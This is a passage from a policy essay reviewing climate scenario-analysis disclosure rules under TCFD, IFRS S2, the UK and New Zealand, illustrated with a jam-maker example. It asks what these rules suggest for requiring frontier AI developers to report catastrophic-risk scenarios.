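# Lessons from mandated climate scenario disclosure for requiring AI risk scenario reporting

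## What scenario analysis is and how it became a reporting duty

In climate scenario disclosure, a company describes several ways the climate and climate policy might develop over the coming decades, works out how its business would fare in each, and publishes the results. Since 2021 several countries have required this of large companies and financial firms, so there is now a record of published reports, official reviews and academic studies. That record is relevant to lawmakers now deciding what the companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models should publish about the worst outcomes those models could cause.

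Scenario analysis means working out how an organisation would fare in several possible futures, without claiming that any of them will happen. The IFRS Foundation, the body responsible for international accounting standards, defines it in its factsheet *Climate resilience and climate-related scenario analysis requirements in IFRS S2* (2026) as a process for identifying and assessing "a potential range of outcomes of future events" when the future is uncertain.

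### A small example

An imagined jam maker makes a profit of €2 million a year, holds €500,000 in cash, buys most of its fruit from one river valley and spends €1 million a year on gas for its kettles. Its managers write two short stories about the company in 2035. In the first, governments have put a high price on carbon emissions and the gas bill has risen by 80 per cent, so profit falls to €1.2 million. In the second, governments have done little and gas is still cheap, but frost or drought ruins the valley's harvest one year in four. Replacement fruit then costs an extra €3 million, so the company loses €1 million in the bad year and makes its usual €2 million in each of the other three.

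The two futures call for different preparations, even though their four-year averages are almost the same, at €1.2 million and €1.25 million a year. Electric kettles help only in the first future, and an additional fruit supplier helps only in the second, where the cash reserve would cover just half of one bad year's loss.

The ruined harvest is a physical risk, meaning loss from the changing climate itself. These losses can come from single events like storms and floods or slow shifts like rising seas. The higher gas bill is a transition risk, meaning loss from the move away from fossil fuels, whether through carbon prices, new technology or falling demand.

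A forecast for the same company would combine the possibilities, weighted by likelihood, into one expected profit that could later be checked against the actual figure. The managers' two stories carry no probabilities. The "one year in four" is a detail within the second story, and nobody has estimated how likely that story is. When the US central bank gave six large banks a set of climate scenarios to work through, it described them as "not forecasts or policy prescriptions" (Federal Reserve Board, 2023).

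A stress test, by contrast, calculates losses under one severe, specified shock, usually one that a supervisor has set. The jam maker's bank might ask whether the company could survive two ruined harvests in a row. With losses of €2 million and only €500,000 in cash, it could not survive without new money. For banks, stress test results have consequences. When the Federal Reserve Board (2022) announced the climate exercise, it explained that its stress tests assess whether large banks have enough capital to keep lending through a severe recession, whereas the climate analysis was exploratory and would not affect capital. Climate disclosure rules generally call for exploratory analysis.

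### From Shell's planners to the TCFD

Scenario analysis developed in corporate planning, above all at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell. Wilkinson and Kupers, two former insiders, recount this history in *Living in the Futures* (2013). In 1965 Shell introduced a computer system for planning its cash flow six years ahead. Much of its output was wrong even over that period, and executives shut it down in the early 1970s. Meanwhile, a small team under Ted Newland, which Pierre Wack later joined, was writing alternative accounts of the future. It completed its first formal round in November 1971. Newland and Wack required only that a scenario be plausible, whereas American futurists of the time attached likelihoods to their scenarios and French futurists focused on what ought to happen.

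Shell's scenarios of 1971 and 1972 described a world in which power over oil passed from consumers to producing countries, which then cut output. When the oil crisis came in October 1973, the company's managing directors had already considered a comparable case. The episode made the method famous, but Wilkinson and Kupers, who interviewed almost every surviving veteran of the operation, found no solid example of Shell anticipating events better than other companies did. They do report benefits that are harder to measure, such as executives noticing their own assumptions and adapting faster in a crisis. Even these benefits depended on the attention of Shell's leaders, who largely ignored the scenarios of the 1980s, and the operation came close to shutting down at least three times. Wack borrowed the phrase "corporate rain dance" to describe planning that is repeated each year as a routine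 and changes nothing.

Shell did most of its scenario work in private. It began releasing public versions of its global scenarios only in 1992, shortened and after a delay that let the company use them first. Planners built scenario analysis for frank argument among colleagues, but under a disclosure rule companies have to use it in front of investors and competitors.

Financial regulators took up the idea in 2015, as *Shifting the focus of sustainability accounting from impacts to risks and dependencies* (O'Dwyer and Unerman, 2020) recounts. That April, the G20 finance ministers and central bank governors asked the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, to review how the financial sector could take account of climate change. The board's chair, Mark Carney, who was also Governor of the Bank of England, described a "tragedy of the horizon", in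 which the damage arrives long after the period over which investors and managers plan. In December he announced the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD), chaired by Michael Bloomberg, which published voluntary recommendations in 2017. Most earlier environmental reporting frameworks dealt with a company's effect on the environment, whereas the TCFD asked how a changing climate would affect the company's finances.

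The recommendations have four headings, with eleven more detailed disclosures beneath them.

| Heading | What the TCFD asked a company to disclose | What the jam maker might report |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | How the board oversees climate risks and opportunities, and what part management plays | The finance director briefs the board on fruit supply twice a year |
| Strategy | The risks and opportunities it has found, their effect on the business and its financial planning, and the resilience of its strategy | The two 2035 scenarios and a plan to sign a second supplier |
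| Risk management | How it identifies, assesses and manages climate risks, and how this fits its wider risk management | Harvest failure stands on the same risk register as machine breakdowns and unpaid invoices |
| Metrics and targets | The measures and targets it uses, including greenhouse gas emissions | Emissions from the kettles, and a target to buy no more than half its fruit from the valley |

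The TCFD's *Recommended Disclosures* cover scenario analysis under Strategy, where a company should "describe the resilience of the organisation's strategy" while "taking into consideration different climate-related scenarios, including a 2°C or lower scenario". Limiting warming to 2°C above pre-industrial levels implies steep cuts in fossil fuel use, so this scenario is a hard test of transition risk but a mild test of physical risk. The accompanying guidance therefore adds scenarios with greater physical risk "where relevant". It suggests that companies discuss where climate change might affect their strategies, how those strategies might change and what the financial effect could be. Companies with more than a billion dollars in annual revenue "should consider" a more robust analysis.

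According to Mainstreaming Climate's *TCFD 2019 Status Report*, a summary of the task force's review, three out of five surveyed companies that regarded climate risk as material and used scenarios to test their strategies did not disclose how resilient those strategies were. Investors therefore could not see analysis that these companies had already done. The task force attributed the lack of disclosure to inexperience, because companies were still learning to use scenarios internally.

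### What IFRS S2 changed

In June 2023 the IFRS Foundation's International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB) issued a climate reporting standard, IFRS S2. It replaced the TCFD recommendations and binds companies in countries that write it into their own rules. The IFRS Foundation's *Comparison IFRS S2 Climate-related Disclosures with the TCFD recommendations* (2023) finds the new standard consistent with all eleven TCFD disclosures. However, the two differ considerably in detail on scenario analysis.

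Scenario analysis became compulsory under the ISSB's *IFRS S2 Climate-related Disclosures* (2023), which states that a company "shall use climate-related scenario analysis" to assess its resilience. An earlier draft had allowed another method for companies "unable to do so". The ISSB's *Basis for Conclusions on IFRS S2 Climate-related Disclosures* explains that the board deleted those words after some respondents feared companies would use them to opt out. Instead, the board let companies match the effort to their exposure and their means. A small jam maker, for example, could write narratives with few numbers, at least at first. A large energy company with modelling staff could not, and a highly exposed company cannot use a lack of skills as a reason to do less if it can afford to acquire them.

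The board also dropped the 2°C scenario. It reasoned that naming particular scenarios would be impractical, and that they would date quickly and might not fit a company's circumstances or "management's view of what is plausible". A company instead chooses its own scenarios, explains why they are relevant and states whether any of them matches the latest international climate agreement. It needs a reasonable basis for its choice, but no rule sets how severe the scenarios must be, so optimistic managers can judge harsh ones implausible and leave them out.

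A company also does not have to publish the results of its scenario analysis. The ISSB requires it to disclose only management's reading of the analysis, together with the inputs and main assumptions. Under this part of the standard, the jam maker could call its strategy resilient and mention uncertainty about harvests without disclosing the €1 million loss. A separate part requires companies to disclose the expected financial effects of climate risks, in figures unless the uncertainty is too great or the company lacks the skills. A company must reassess its resilience every year, but it needs to repeat the underlying analysis only when it redoes its strategic plan, for example every three to five years.

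All this leaves room for boilerplate, text so general that it could appear unchanged in another company's report. The jam maker, an airline or a bank could each write, "Climate change may disrupt our supply chain, and we monitor the situation closely." Grant Thornton's *IFRS Example Sustainability Disclosures* (2026) reminds preparers that the companion standard, IFRS S1, warns against such writing.

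### Three routes from disclosure to lower risk

The ISSB did not set out to tell companies how to run themselves, so a published scenario analysis reduces climate risk only if someone acts on it, for example by moving a factory off a flood plain. In the 2015 speech, quoted in ImpactAlpha's *Climate Finance*, Carney hoped for a "virtuous circle" of better understanding of risks, better pricing by investors and better decisions by policymakers. This suggests three ways disclosure could lead to action, and each would leave different evidence.

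**Managers learn by doing the analysis.** In a 2019 Bank of England speech, Carney credited TCFD reporting with "encouraging learning by doing". The jam maker's managers may never have calculated the cost of a lost harvest before a rule required it. If managers do learn this way, the analysis should change some of their decisions, such as whether to add a supplier, cancel a plant or hold a larger reserve. If a consultant writes the scenarios and the budget stays the same, the exercise was only a ritual, like Wack's rain dance. Board papers and interviews can show whether the analysis led to a decision, and companies under the rule should change more than similar companies outside it. Managers' own statements that the exercise was useful count for less, because few people admit in a survey that they wasted their time.

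Disclosure could change what companies do through investors' reactions. In December 2016 remarks carried by the Bank for International Settlements, Carney argued that without the right information, markets will adjust to climate change in a way that is "incomplete, late and potentially destabilising". With that information, lenders can charge exposed companies more and shareholders can press them to change. This argument assumes that markets price risk well once they have the facts, which O'Dwyer and Unerman call "a contested ideological belief". Share prices or loan terms that move when companies publish their analyses, or shareholder votes that cite them, would support the argument if the companies then changed what they do. Without that change, a price movement shows only that investors read the report.

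The oil company Exxon is an early example of how shareholder pressure can fall short. ImpactAlpha reports that Exxon carried out a limited scenario exercise only after its shareholders voted for one, with the large asset managers BlackRock and Vanguard siding against management. Exxon then announced that its oil assets faced "little risk", and critics soon asked for a more detailed disclosure.

**Regulators or the public hold the company to what it wrote.** In Carney's modest version, policymakers would better understand how well prepared companies were. In a stronger version, a regulator questions a weak analysis, a court treats a false statement as misleading, or journalists compare a published plan with what the company later did. Evidence for the stronger version would be cases like these in which the company then corrected its conduct, not just its wording. This requires statements specific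 enough to turn out false, so boilerplate almost entirely prevents it.

Boilerplate also weakens the investor route, because investors cannot use text that fits every company to tell companies apart. It is weaker evidence about whether managers learned anything, since one company can analyse its risks thoroughly but publish something bland on legal advice, while another can buy a polished report that its managers never read. Studies that grade the text of reports therefore cannot settle whether managers learned. Even when studies find better risk management among companies with fuller reports, the reporting may not be the cause, because well-run companies may simply write fuller reports.

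### The question for AI

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some laws and codes already call for these developers to report on catastrophic risk, the risk that a model causes mass casualties or very large damage. The thresholds differ between laws. A scenario duty modelled on the climate rules would require each developer to describe how its models could contribute to a catastrophe, assess whether its safeguards would work, and publish the analysis.

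Climate reporting is an imperfect model for AI risk reporting. The jam maker reports on an outside danger to its own profits, so its investors have a direct reason to care. A frontier developer would report on a danger that its own product creates, mostly for other people. Would a legal duty to report lead developers to make catastrophe less likely, or only to publish more about it?

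## The United Kingdom: what companies reported when scenario analysis was first required

The United Kingdom introduced two climate reporting rules within 15 months of each other. Under the first, a company could leave out scenario analysis if it explained why. The second required the analysis by law and extended it to large private companies, which have no public shareholders asking for it. A university team interviewed people doing the analysis as the first rule took effect, and regulators have since read samples of the reports.

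### Two rules

The first rule came from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK financial markets. It covered companies with a premium listing, at that time the stricter tier of the London market. For financial years beginning on or after 1 January 2021, they had to state in their annual reports whether their disclosures were consistent with the TCFD recommendations. The rule was comply or explain, so a company could omit a disclosure if it said why, what it was doing to make the disclosure in future, and by when. A year later the FCA extended the rule to companies with a standard listing.

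In its 2022 review of the first reports, the FCA restated that it would ordinarily expect companies to make seven of the eleven disclosures. These were all the disclosures on governance and risk management, plus those on the climate risks a company had found and their effect on the business. The FCA was more lenient about the other four, and included scenario analysis among them because it accepted that some companies would need time to acquire data and modelling skills.

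The second rule is part of the Companies Act and applies to financial years beginning on or after 6 April 2022. It covers UK companies with more than 500 employees that are banks or insurers, or whose shares trade on the London Stock Exchange's main market or on AIM, its market for smaller companies. It also covers private companies and partnerships with more than 500 employees and a turnover above £500 million. The government expected the rule to cover about 1,350 corporate groups, more than half of them private. Directors may still leave out the scenario analysis if they reasonably believe that readers can understand the business without it, but they must explain why. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which oversees company reporting and audit, checks compliance.

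### Why the government asked for words and not figures

The government had first proposed to leave scenario analysis out of the Companies Act duty. Of the 137 responses to its consultation, 41 per cent agreed and 43 per cent disagreed or wanted at least a qualitative analysis. Another 10 per cent wanted a timetable for adding the requirement later. The official impact assessment, the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Mandating climate-related financial disclosures by publicly quoted companies, large private companies* (2021), then compared three versions of the duty.

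| Version of the duty | Estimated cost to business per year, all climate disclosures | Scenario work for each group |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary scenario analysis | £131.1 million | None required |
| Compulsory qualitative analysis (chosen) | £164.7 million | One analyst for six months, £34,700 in the first year and £26,000 a year afterwards |
| Compulsory quantitative analysis | £227.5 million | Two analysts for six months each, £69,400 in the first year and £52,000 a year afterwards, plus £112,400 once to build a model |

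Requiring a written analysis therefore added about £34 million to the annual cost, and requiring figures would have added a further £63 million. The department rejected the voluntary version because it fell short of the TCFD's long-term expectations and the government's commitments. It rejected the quantitative version because companies had too little time and too few skilled staff. Research it commissioned from the consultancy AECOM suggested that only about 14 per cent of large private companies were already doing scenario analysis in line with the TCFD. The TCFD's guidance also advised companies to begin with qualitative analysis and move to figures as they gained experience, so the department presented the qualitative requirement as a first phase.

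The department also considered and rejected a "comply or explain" approach. It expected that companies under little outside pressure, especially private ones, would choose to explain. They would still have to pay for legal advice and an internal assessment first, and would learn little about their risks. Some companies had told AECOM that their boards would not give climate risk enough attention until the law required it.

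These cost estimates rest on rough assumptions. For example, the department assumed that 43 employees at each parent company would read 125 pages of guidance at six minutes a page, at a cost of £21,800, almost two-thirds of what it allowed for writing the scenarios. It put no monetary value on the benefits because it could not estimate how much money investors would move. It therefore chose written analysis based on a judgement about what companies could manage in 2022, without evidence that written scenarios lead to better decisions than calculated ones. The department scheduled a full review of the duty for 2027 and expected the main difficulty to be showing that the rule had caused any benefits.

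### What companies claimed and what they had written

The first test of the FCA's rule came in early 2022. The FCA reviewed all 171 premium listed companies with a December 2021 year end that had published their annual reports by the end of April. It first tallied the companies' own statements about whether they had complied. It then closely read the reports of 31 large, medium and small companies from 11 sectors and compared them with the TCFD's detailed guidance.

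| TCFD disclosure | Share of the 171 companies that claimed to meet it | What the FCA found in the 31 reports |
|---|---|---|
| The board's oversight of climate risk | 98% | About two-thirds met the guidance at least partly |
| Management's role | 98% | About half met it at least partly |
| How the company manages climate risks | 96% | Text often inconsistent with the guidance |
| Resilience under different scenarios | 76% | About two-thirds gave at least a qualitative result |

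Fewer companies claimed to comply with the scenario analysis disclosure than with any of the other ten. For the three risk management disclosures, 96 to 98 per cent claimed compliance. In the larger group, 24 per cent admitted falling short on scenario analysis, and a third of the smaller group published no result. These shares are broadly similar, so companies were fairly candid about scenarios.

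The claims about governance were much less accurate. The percentages for the two groups are not strictly comparable, because the FCA deliberately included small companies among the 31. However, all 31 came from the original 171, and only three of the 171 said they had not met the item on management's role. Even if all three were among the 31, roughly a dozen others in that group must have claimed to meet the item when the FCA thought they had not.

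All but one of the 31 companies described their governance at least at a high level, but details were often missing. Even among those that at least partly met the guidance on management's role, many did not name the people accountable, and they often said little or nothing about how managers were kept informed about climate issues. The TCFD's recommendation on this point is a single sentence, and the detail is in the accompanying guidance, which the FCA had told companies to consult. A company that compared its text only with that sentence could honestly claim to have followed the recommendation, even if it fell short of the guidance.

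The claims about scenarios were probably more accurate because a company can hardly say it has published a scenario result when its report contains none, and under comply or explain it could admit the omission with little consequence. Whether a paragraph on governance says enough is a matter of judgement, and companies were judging their own paragraphs on an item where the FCA expected them to comply. Self-declared compliance was therefore a reasonable guide to whether a disclosure existed, but a poor guide to its quality. The FCA found that some companies had claimed compliance on the basis of very little text, and said it might take action over those claims.

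For the same reason, the 76 per cent figure shows only that many companies had published something about scenarios. Most of the analysis was qualitative, and some companies said little about how their strategies might have to change. One had analysed only a worst case of 4.5°C of warming and planned to add a 1.5°C scenario the following year. In a parallel review of 25 larger companies, most in industries with high climate exposure, the FRC found that seven had quantified their results.

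Reporting did increase quickly, though. Fewer than a third of the 31 companies published a scenario result for 2020, before the rule, compared with about two-thirds for 2021. The impact assessment cites a TCFD survey of 1,701 companies worldwide in which voluntary disclosure of all kinds rose by an average of six percentage points between 2017 and 2019. The two samples are very different, and investors were also asking for more by 2021, but such a large jump in one year suggests that the rule affected what companies published.

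The companies that skipped the analysis were usually the smallest, and they tended not to count climate change among their principal risks. Scenario analysis is one of the main ways to find out whether climate change is a serious danger to a company, so although it seems reasonable to exempt companies that are barely affected, they are harder to identify without it. The jam maker could call climate change a minor risk, skip the scenarios for that reason and never calculate the cost of a ruined harvest. The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy had warned in 2021 that some companies may have decided they were not materially exposed without doing the work to support that view.

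### Reviews under the compulsory rules

Making scenario analysis mandatory did not get every company to report it. In January 2025 the FRC published a review of 20 companies reporting under the Companies Act duty, and several gave no scenario analysis.

Financial firms had a similar problem, even though their requirement was more precise. Since 2022 the FCA has phased in climate reporting rules for asset managers, life insurers and the pension providers it regulates. (Trustee-run pension schemes report under separate rules.) Each firm publishes a report on itself and separate reports on its funds or products. The product reports must show the effect of three climate scenarios. The FCA (2025) reviewed ten reports on firms and 77 on products, and found that only about half of the product reports covered all three scenarios. Firms could generally report past emissions, but some struggled to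 produce figures about the future.

This failure was at least easy to detect, because the rule specified a number of scenarios and readers could count them. They could not check in the same way whether a general description of resilience was adequate. The missing scenarios also made it harder to compare funds, which the reports were partly meant to allow.

Firms told the FCA that the rules had helped them treat climate change as a material risk, build up their skills and bring climate into their strategies. This partly supports the idea that managers learn by doing the analysis, but the evidence comes from trade associations and seven firms speaking to their own regulator, and the review does not identify decisions that changed as a result. Firms received few responses from ordinary savers, particularly on product reports, which were often hard to find and which some firms thought too complex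 for that audience. According to its page *Sustainability reporting requirements*, the FCA reduced the product reporting requirements in September 2026.

### What the analysis did inside companies

*Scenario Analysis in Corporate Reporting* (Charnock, 2021), a study the FRC commissioned from Alliance Manchester Business School, draws on interviews with 44 people at 16 large listed companies. The interviews took place between June and August 2021, before the first compulsory reports came out. The team also searched 487 reports from companies in the FTSE 350, an index of the largest firms on the London market, and found only 39 companies with fairly extensive scenario disclosures. The interviewees were mostly early and willing adopters, so their companies probably show what scenario analysis can do under favourable conditions.

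Companies usually began with workshops for staff from finance, risk, sustainability and the parts of the business most exposed to climate change. The staff drew up a long list of possible effects and ranked them by size and likelihood. Consultants often did the technical modelling, but many interviewees thought the discussions were more valuable than the numbers. At one consumer company, the property team used regional climate data to pick out sites at risk of flooding, then examined each one. Two buildings beside the same river could have very different flood risks, because one bank was a flood plain and the other was eight metres higher.

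Some of this work led to practical changes. Companies looked for alternative raw materials and began building relationships with new suppliers, and some discussed with insurers whether flood protection would lower their premiums. A utility wrote a template that made site managers consider how local conditions might change, so that the most serious risks could reach the company's main risk register. Companies benefited more as they repeated the exercise. A first attempt mostly taught people what the method involved and whom to ask, and two teams saw no value in it for their business.

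One of the 16 companies aimed only to meet the minimum disclosure requirements. It spent heavily on outside consultants, developed few skills of its own and kept the exercise separate from strategic planning. Several interviewees suspected that this approach would be more common among companies that had not yet reacted to the coming rules. If they were right, the study understates how often companies comply with a mandate without developing their own skills or using the analysis in strategic planning.

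Even among the enthusiasts, the analysis rarely affected strategy. In four of the interviews, teams said that discussions had gone as far as moving the business away from carbon-intensive sectors. Most companies, including some on their second or third round of analysis, used the results only to manage particular risks. Part of the difficulty was that many climate effects fall outside normal planning cycles. Teams had more success when they presented a distant risk as a decision about today's investment, such as how to build a new shop meant to last 25 years. The link to strategy was even weaker in the published reports, where very few companies connected the scenarios to their targets and some stated outright that the analysis played no part in business planning.

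### Pressure to leave out the worst case

Charnock also found that publication could distort the analysis. Three of the interviewed teams had tried to disclose the financial effects of different scenarios, and all three met resistance from their chief financial officers, who usually objected that the damaging scenarios looked unlikely. The officers were treating scenarios as forecasts, but their reaction is understandable because their job includes reassuring investors. An interviewee at a utility said that "people are unwilling to contemplate the worst-case scenario."

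More seriously, an interviewee at a communication services company said its divisions had become reluctant to bring forward their worst cases because the company would have to publish the results. If so, the duty to disclose would damage the internal analysis as well as the report, and managers would learn less than they would from a private analysis. The interviewee added that with no mandated scenarios, a company could essentially pick what it wanted. Apart from the TCFD's scenario of 2°C or lower, which is a mild test of physical risk, no rule set a minimum severity for UK companies' scenarios. Several interviewees had left out high warming because they thought it too catastrophic to be worth analysing.

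Publication also had a useful effect. Someone at another communication services company, or possibly the same one, called disclosure "an unexpectedly powerful way to drive conversation". Divisions that had to state their main climate risk publicly, in writing, became committed to it, and the approval process brought the text before the audit committee and the board. Both effects occur because people are more careful about what they publish. That care helps establish who owns a risk, but it hinders discussion of how bad the outcome could be.

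### The 2026 decision

Regulators had long intended "comply or explain" to be temporary for listed companies. In February 2026 the government published the UK Sustainability Reporting Standards (UK SRS), its versions of the international standards, including a climate standard, UK SRS S2, that corresponds to IFRS S2. CMS's *UK Government Publishes Final Sustainability Reporting Standards* (2026) notes that companies could use the standards voluntarily from then on, and that the FCA was already consulting on requiring listed companies to apply them.

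The FCA's proposal, published in January, would have made the climate standard compulsory except for emissions from a company's suppliers and customers, which would have stayed on a comply-or-explain basis. According to Global ELR's *FCA consults on UK SRS aligned disclosure rules for UK listings* (2026), the FCA justified this by citing the steady improvement in TCFD reporting since 2021.

On 30 September 2026 the FCA dropped the compulsory element. The Reuters report *UK regulator abandons mandatory climate disclosures for listed companies* (Seers, 2026) attributes the reversal to companies' concerns about implementation, costs and competitiveness. The FCA had never made climate disclosure fully compulsory for listed companies, so in practice it updated the standard and kept the existing opt-out. The new rules, set out in the FCA's *PS26/19* (2026), apply to financial years starting on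 or after 1 January 2027, with the first reports due in 2028.

The FCA's published list of the main differences between the UK and international standards includes none on scenario analysis. A company that complies fully must therefore carry out scenario analysis on the same terms as IFRS S2, using scenarios it chooses itself. A company that does not want to do this can explain why instead.

The FCA's decision changes only the listing rules, so large UK companies with a listing must still produce a scenario analysis or justify its absence under the Companies Act. Foreign companies listed in London, about a fifth of the 171 in the 2022 review, are outside the Act and are subject only to the comply or explain rule. The government has not decided whether to require the new standards more widely. BDO's *Sustainability reporting requirements and regulations for UK companies* says the government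 will consider the question in a broader programme to modernise corporate reporting.

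## New Zealand: compulsory scenarios and an official evaluation

New Zealand's climate reporting rule gave companies less freedom than the British rules did. Companies could not skip scenario analysis by explaining why they had left it out, and the standard fixed how much warming their scenarios had to cover. The body that wrote the standard also paid a university team to find out whether the rule was working. By the time the team reported, in July 2026, the government had decided to exempt more than half of the organisations covered.

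### What the rule demanded

Parliament passed the law in 2021, and it applied to financial years beginning on or after 1 January 2023. About 170 organisations had to report, according to *Mandatory climate-related disclosures*, a guide from the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE). They included banks and fund managers with more than NZ$1 billion in assets, large insurers, and companies with more than NZ$60 million of shares or bonds on the stock exchange. The External Reporting Board (XRB), which sets the country's accounting standards, wrote the climate standards, largely following the TCFD. The Financial Markets Authority (FMA) enforces them.

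Each organisation must analyse at least three scenarios, including one with 1.5°C of warming and one with 3°C or more. It must publish a short narrative for each, along with its methods and assumptions, and describe how it built and analysed the scenarios. It can leave out immaterial information, meaning information that could not reasonably be expected to influence investors and lenders. The law requires an independent reviewer to check the greenhouse gas figures, but not the scenarios.

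The 3°C requirement resembles a minimum severity rule, which requires a reported scenario to be at least as harsh as a stated level. British companies had no such rule for high warming, and several left out high-warming scenarios. However, New Zealand sets a minimum for the temperature, not for the loss. Two jam makers could describe a world 3°C warmer, one with a ruined harvest every fourth year and the other with a slightly longer growing season, and both would meet the requirement.

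The duty also ends at publication. The FMA's *Climate-related Disclosures* (2025) described the regime as "mandatory disclosure, not mandatory action". A company may report a serious risk and add that it has no plan to deal with it. Any change in conduct therefore has to come from what managers learn, from investors or from outside pressure.

### What the regulator found in the statements

The first official review, the FMA's *Climate-related Disclosures* (2024), covered 70 statements. The FMA was broadly satisfied with them as a first attempt but found something to improve in almost all of them. It considered scenario analysis one of the harder parts.

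Some statements had no scenario narratives, or only a sentence or two. Others listed assumptions about a future state without explaining how the world would get there. Some companies described at length how they had built their scenarios but wrote little about what would happen to the company in them. Most used global, national or industry scenarios written by others, and often didn't make clear what they had changed to fit their own business.

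The FMA also noticed that some companies seemed to have ranked their scenarios from low to high risk, with 1.5°C as the mild case, 3°C as the severe case and the third somewhere in between. But the 1.5°C scenario is meant to be the hard test of transition risk, in which the jam maker's gas bill rises by 80 per cent, so a company that treats it as the safe future is likely to understate that risk. A company can also understate transition risk at 3°C if it assumes that a hotter world brings only floods and droughts, with no sudden change of policy. The standard specified precise temperatures, but companies could still comply with scenarios that were too mild to test them properly.

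Boilerplate was common enough for the FMA to warn against it. Some companies published long lists of risks to their industry without explaining which ones mattered to them. Some named Cyclone Gabrielle, which struck New Zealand in February 2023, as a current climate impact but did not say whether or how it had affected them.

In August 2025 the FMA added 39 statements, bringing the total to 109, and reported broadly the same findings. It also found that some companies had made the technical error of assessing physical risk using only the average of several climate models, which could hide a serious risk. Suppose five models project that summer rainfall in the jam maker's valley will change by −30, −10, +5, +20 and +25 per cent. The average is a 2 per cent increase, so a report that relied on it would not include a drought scenario, even though one model projects 30 per cent less rain.

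The third review, in May 2026, covered 62 statements from the second year of reporting. In *Climate disclosures improving, but sharper focus needed on physical risks and impacts* (2026), the FMA credited companies with clearer structure, better emissions data and better descriptions of governance and risk management, but still wanted them to explain which assets a particular hazard threatened and how their plans responded. The law firm Chapman Tripp reports in *Climate-related disclosures* (2026) that some companies had simply referred readers to the previous year's scenario analysis, and that the regulator warned against phrases such as "severe weather events".

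These reviews give no figures for how many statements had each scenario fault, so they cannot show whether a fault was rare or typical, or how quickly it was disappearing. In both 2024 and 2025, the FMA also said that it had not requested companies' underlying records and could not comment on whether the statements reflected what companies did in practice.

The FMA could close this gap by checking the records. In 2025 it expected to examine them in sampled reviews for reporting periods starting from January 2026. But according to Chapman Tripp, the FMA said in its 2026 report that it would remain "educative" about the data and analysis behind companies' climate hazards until at least 2030. This gives companies time to build their skills, but for several more years they will face little official pressure to analyse physical risk soundly.

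### Two scores for 700 reports

A team at the University of Otago carried out the evaluation with colleagues in Zurich. *Effectiveness Evaluation of the Aotearoa New Zealand Climate Related Disclosure Framework* (Gehricke, Ellis and colleagues, 2026) draws on two surveys, with 70 respondents in late 2023 and 48 in 2025, as well as 38 interviews, more than 700 company reports and the holdings of 673 investment funds. The team judged the rule against its three legal purposes, which were to make climate a routine part of business decisions, to help companies show foresight and responsibility, and to direct capital more efficiently.

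The researchers measured the reports by turning the standards into 58 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the company names the body responsible for climate risks. One language model selected the paragraphs relevant to each question, and another answered it. The system was right 91 per cent of the time on reports that people had marked by hand and the team had not used for tuning, which means about five wrong answers per report. Gehricke, Leippold and Schimanski cover the technical details in a related paper, *To Disclose, or Not to Disclose* (2026).

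The answers produced two scores. The Disclosure Index is the percentage of the 58 questions that a report answers. Information Richness is the average number of relevant paragraphs per question. Both scores also account for the models' confidence.

Both scores rose sharply when reporting became compulsory, and average Information Richness increased more than tenfold between 2020 and 2023. The team tested whether the rise simply continued an earlier trend and found an additional jump when the rule took effect, for every type of organisation and every part of the standards. This is good evidence that the rule made companies publish more of what it required.

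It is weaker evidence that the reports became more useful, because counting relevant paragraphs rewards length. A company with 116 relevant paragraphs averages two per question. Repeating every paragraph elsewhere in the report would double that average without telling readers anything new. A company that writes one specific paragraph about a ruined harvest scores lower on that question than one that writes four vague paragraphs about extreme weather. The FMA had criticised repetition and long generic lists, warning that they could hide the information that mattered.

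The Disclosure Index avoids the problem of length, but it mostly measures whether a disclosure is present. Only two of its 58 questions mention scenarios. One is whether the company explains how it did the analysis, and the other is whether it explains how it analysed the three required scenarios. A company that had ranked its scenarios from mild to severe could still get a yes on both. A high score therefore has the same weakness as British companies' own claims of compliance.

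### Did managers decide differently?

Gehricke and colleagues relied on self-reports to assess how the disclosure rules affected decisions inside companies. Their surveys asked respondents to rate the rules' effect from 0 (no impact) to 10 (significant impact).

| Area | Average rating in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Disclosure practices and transparency | 6.7 |
| Internal decisions and strategies on climate change | 5.3 |
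| Building climate into planning, lending, insurance and risk management | 5.2 |
| Projects to cut carbon emissions | 4.6 |
| Measures to adapt to climate change, such as stronger infrastructure or more suppliers | 3.7 |

The effect on internal decisions was therefore moderate, and ratings were lower for actions that cost money or changed operations. The average for internal decisions was 5.2 in 2023, but this does not show that the effect held steady, because only organisations that had reported voluntarily before the rule could answer the question that year, whereas all reporting organisations could in 2025.

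The interviews may explain why the averages fell in the middle. Many organisations found that the work brought climate risks before the board, got departments working together and made managers think further ahead. Those with earlier reporting experience or committed leaders gained the most. Yet many also said, particularly in 2025, that their disclosures were separate from corporate strategy and financial planning. One interviewee said the process had "set us up for strong conversations to reallocate capital", but capital had not yet moved substantially.

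Many organisations, especially those new to this kind of reporting, relied heavily on consultants for scenario modelling, which the researchers warn can limit learning inside the company. A consultant can give the jam maker's managers a sound estimate of the loss from a failed harvest, but managers who have not worked through the assumptions themselves may be less likely to question the company's dependence on a single valley.

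Among respondents to a separate question in 2025, 14 of the 19 organisations that had reported before the rule said they had made climate risks part of their overall strategy, compared with 12 of the 25 newer reporters. Companies could be improving with practice, as British interviewees also thought, but it could equally be that those that reported voluntarily had always been more interested in the subject. A single survey cannot separate the two explanations.

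On a scale from 1 to 5, the average importance of transition risk in decision-making fell from 4.2 in 2023 to 3.7 in 2025, and that of physical risk fell from 4.2 to 3.9. Ordinary financial risk stayed at about the same level. These declines are harder to reconcile with the idea that doing the analysis raises managers' concern. Some managers may have examined climate risk and found it smaller than they had feared. The respondents had also changed, and the government announced its plan to shrink the regime during the second survey.

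That announcement probably reduced the number of replies, since some organisations told the researchers they were reluctant to take part in a study of a requirement that would soon stop applying to them. In both years about two-thirds of respondents had signed up to a climate initiative, so the samples probably over-represent organisations sympathetic to the rule. The XRB, which had written the standards, also funded the evaluation and helped to recruit participants. These limitations don't make the answers false, and the team published several results unfavourable to the rule. But the ratings come from a small group of people judging their own organisations, with no comparison group of organisations not covered by the rule.

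### Investors and emissions

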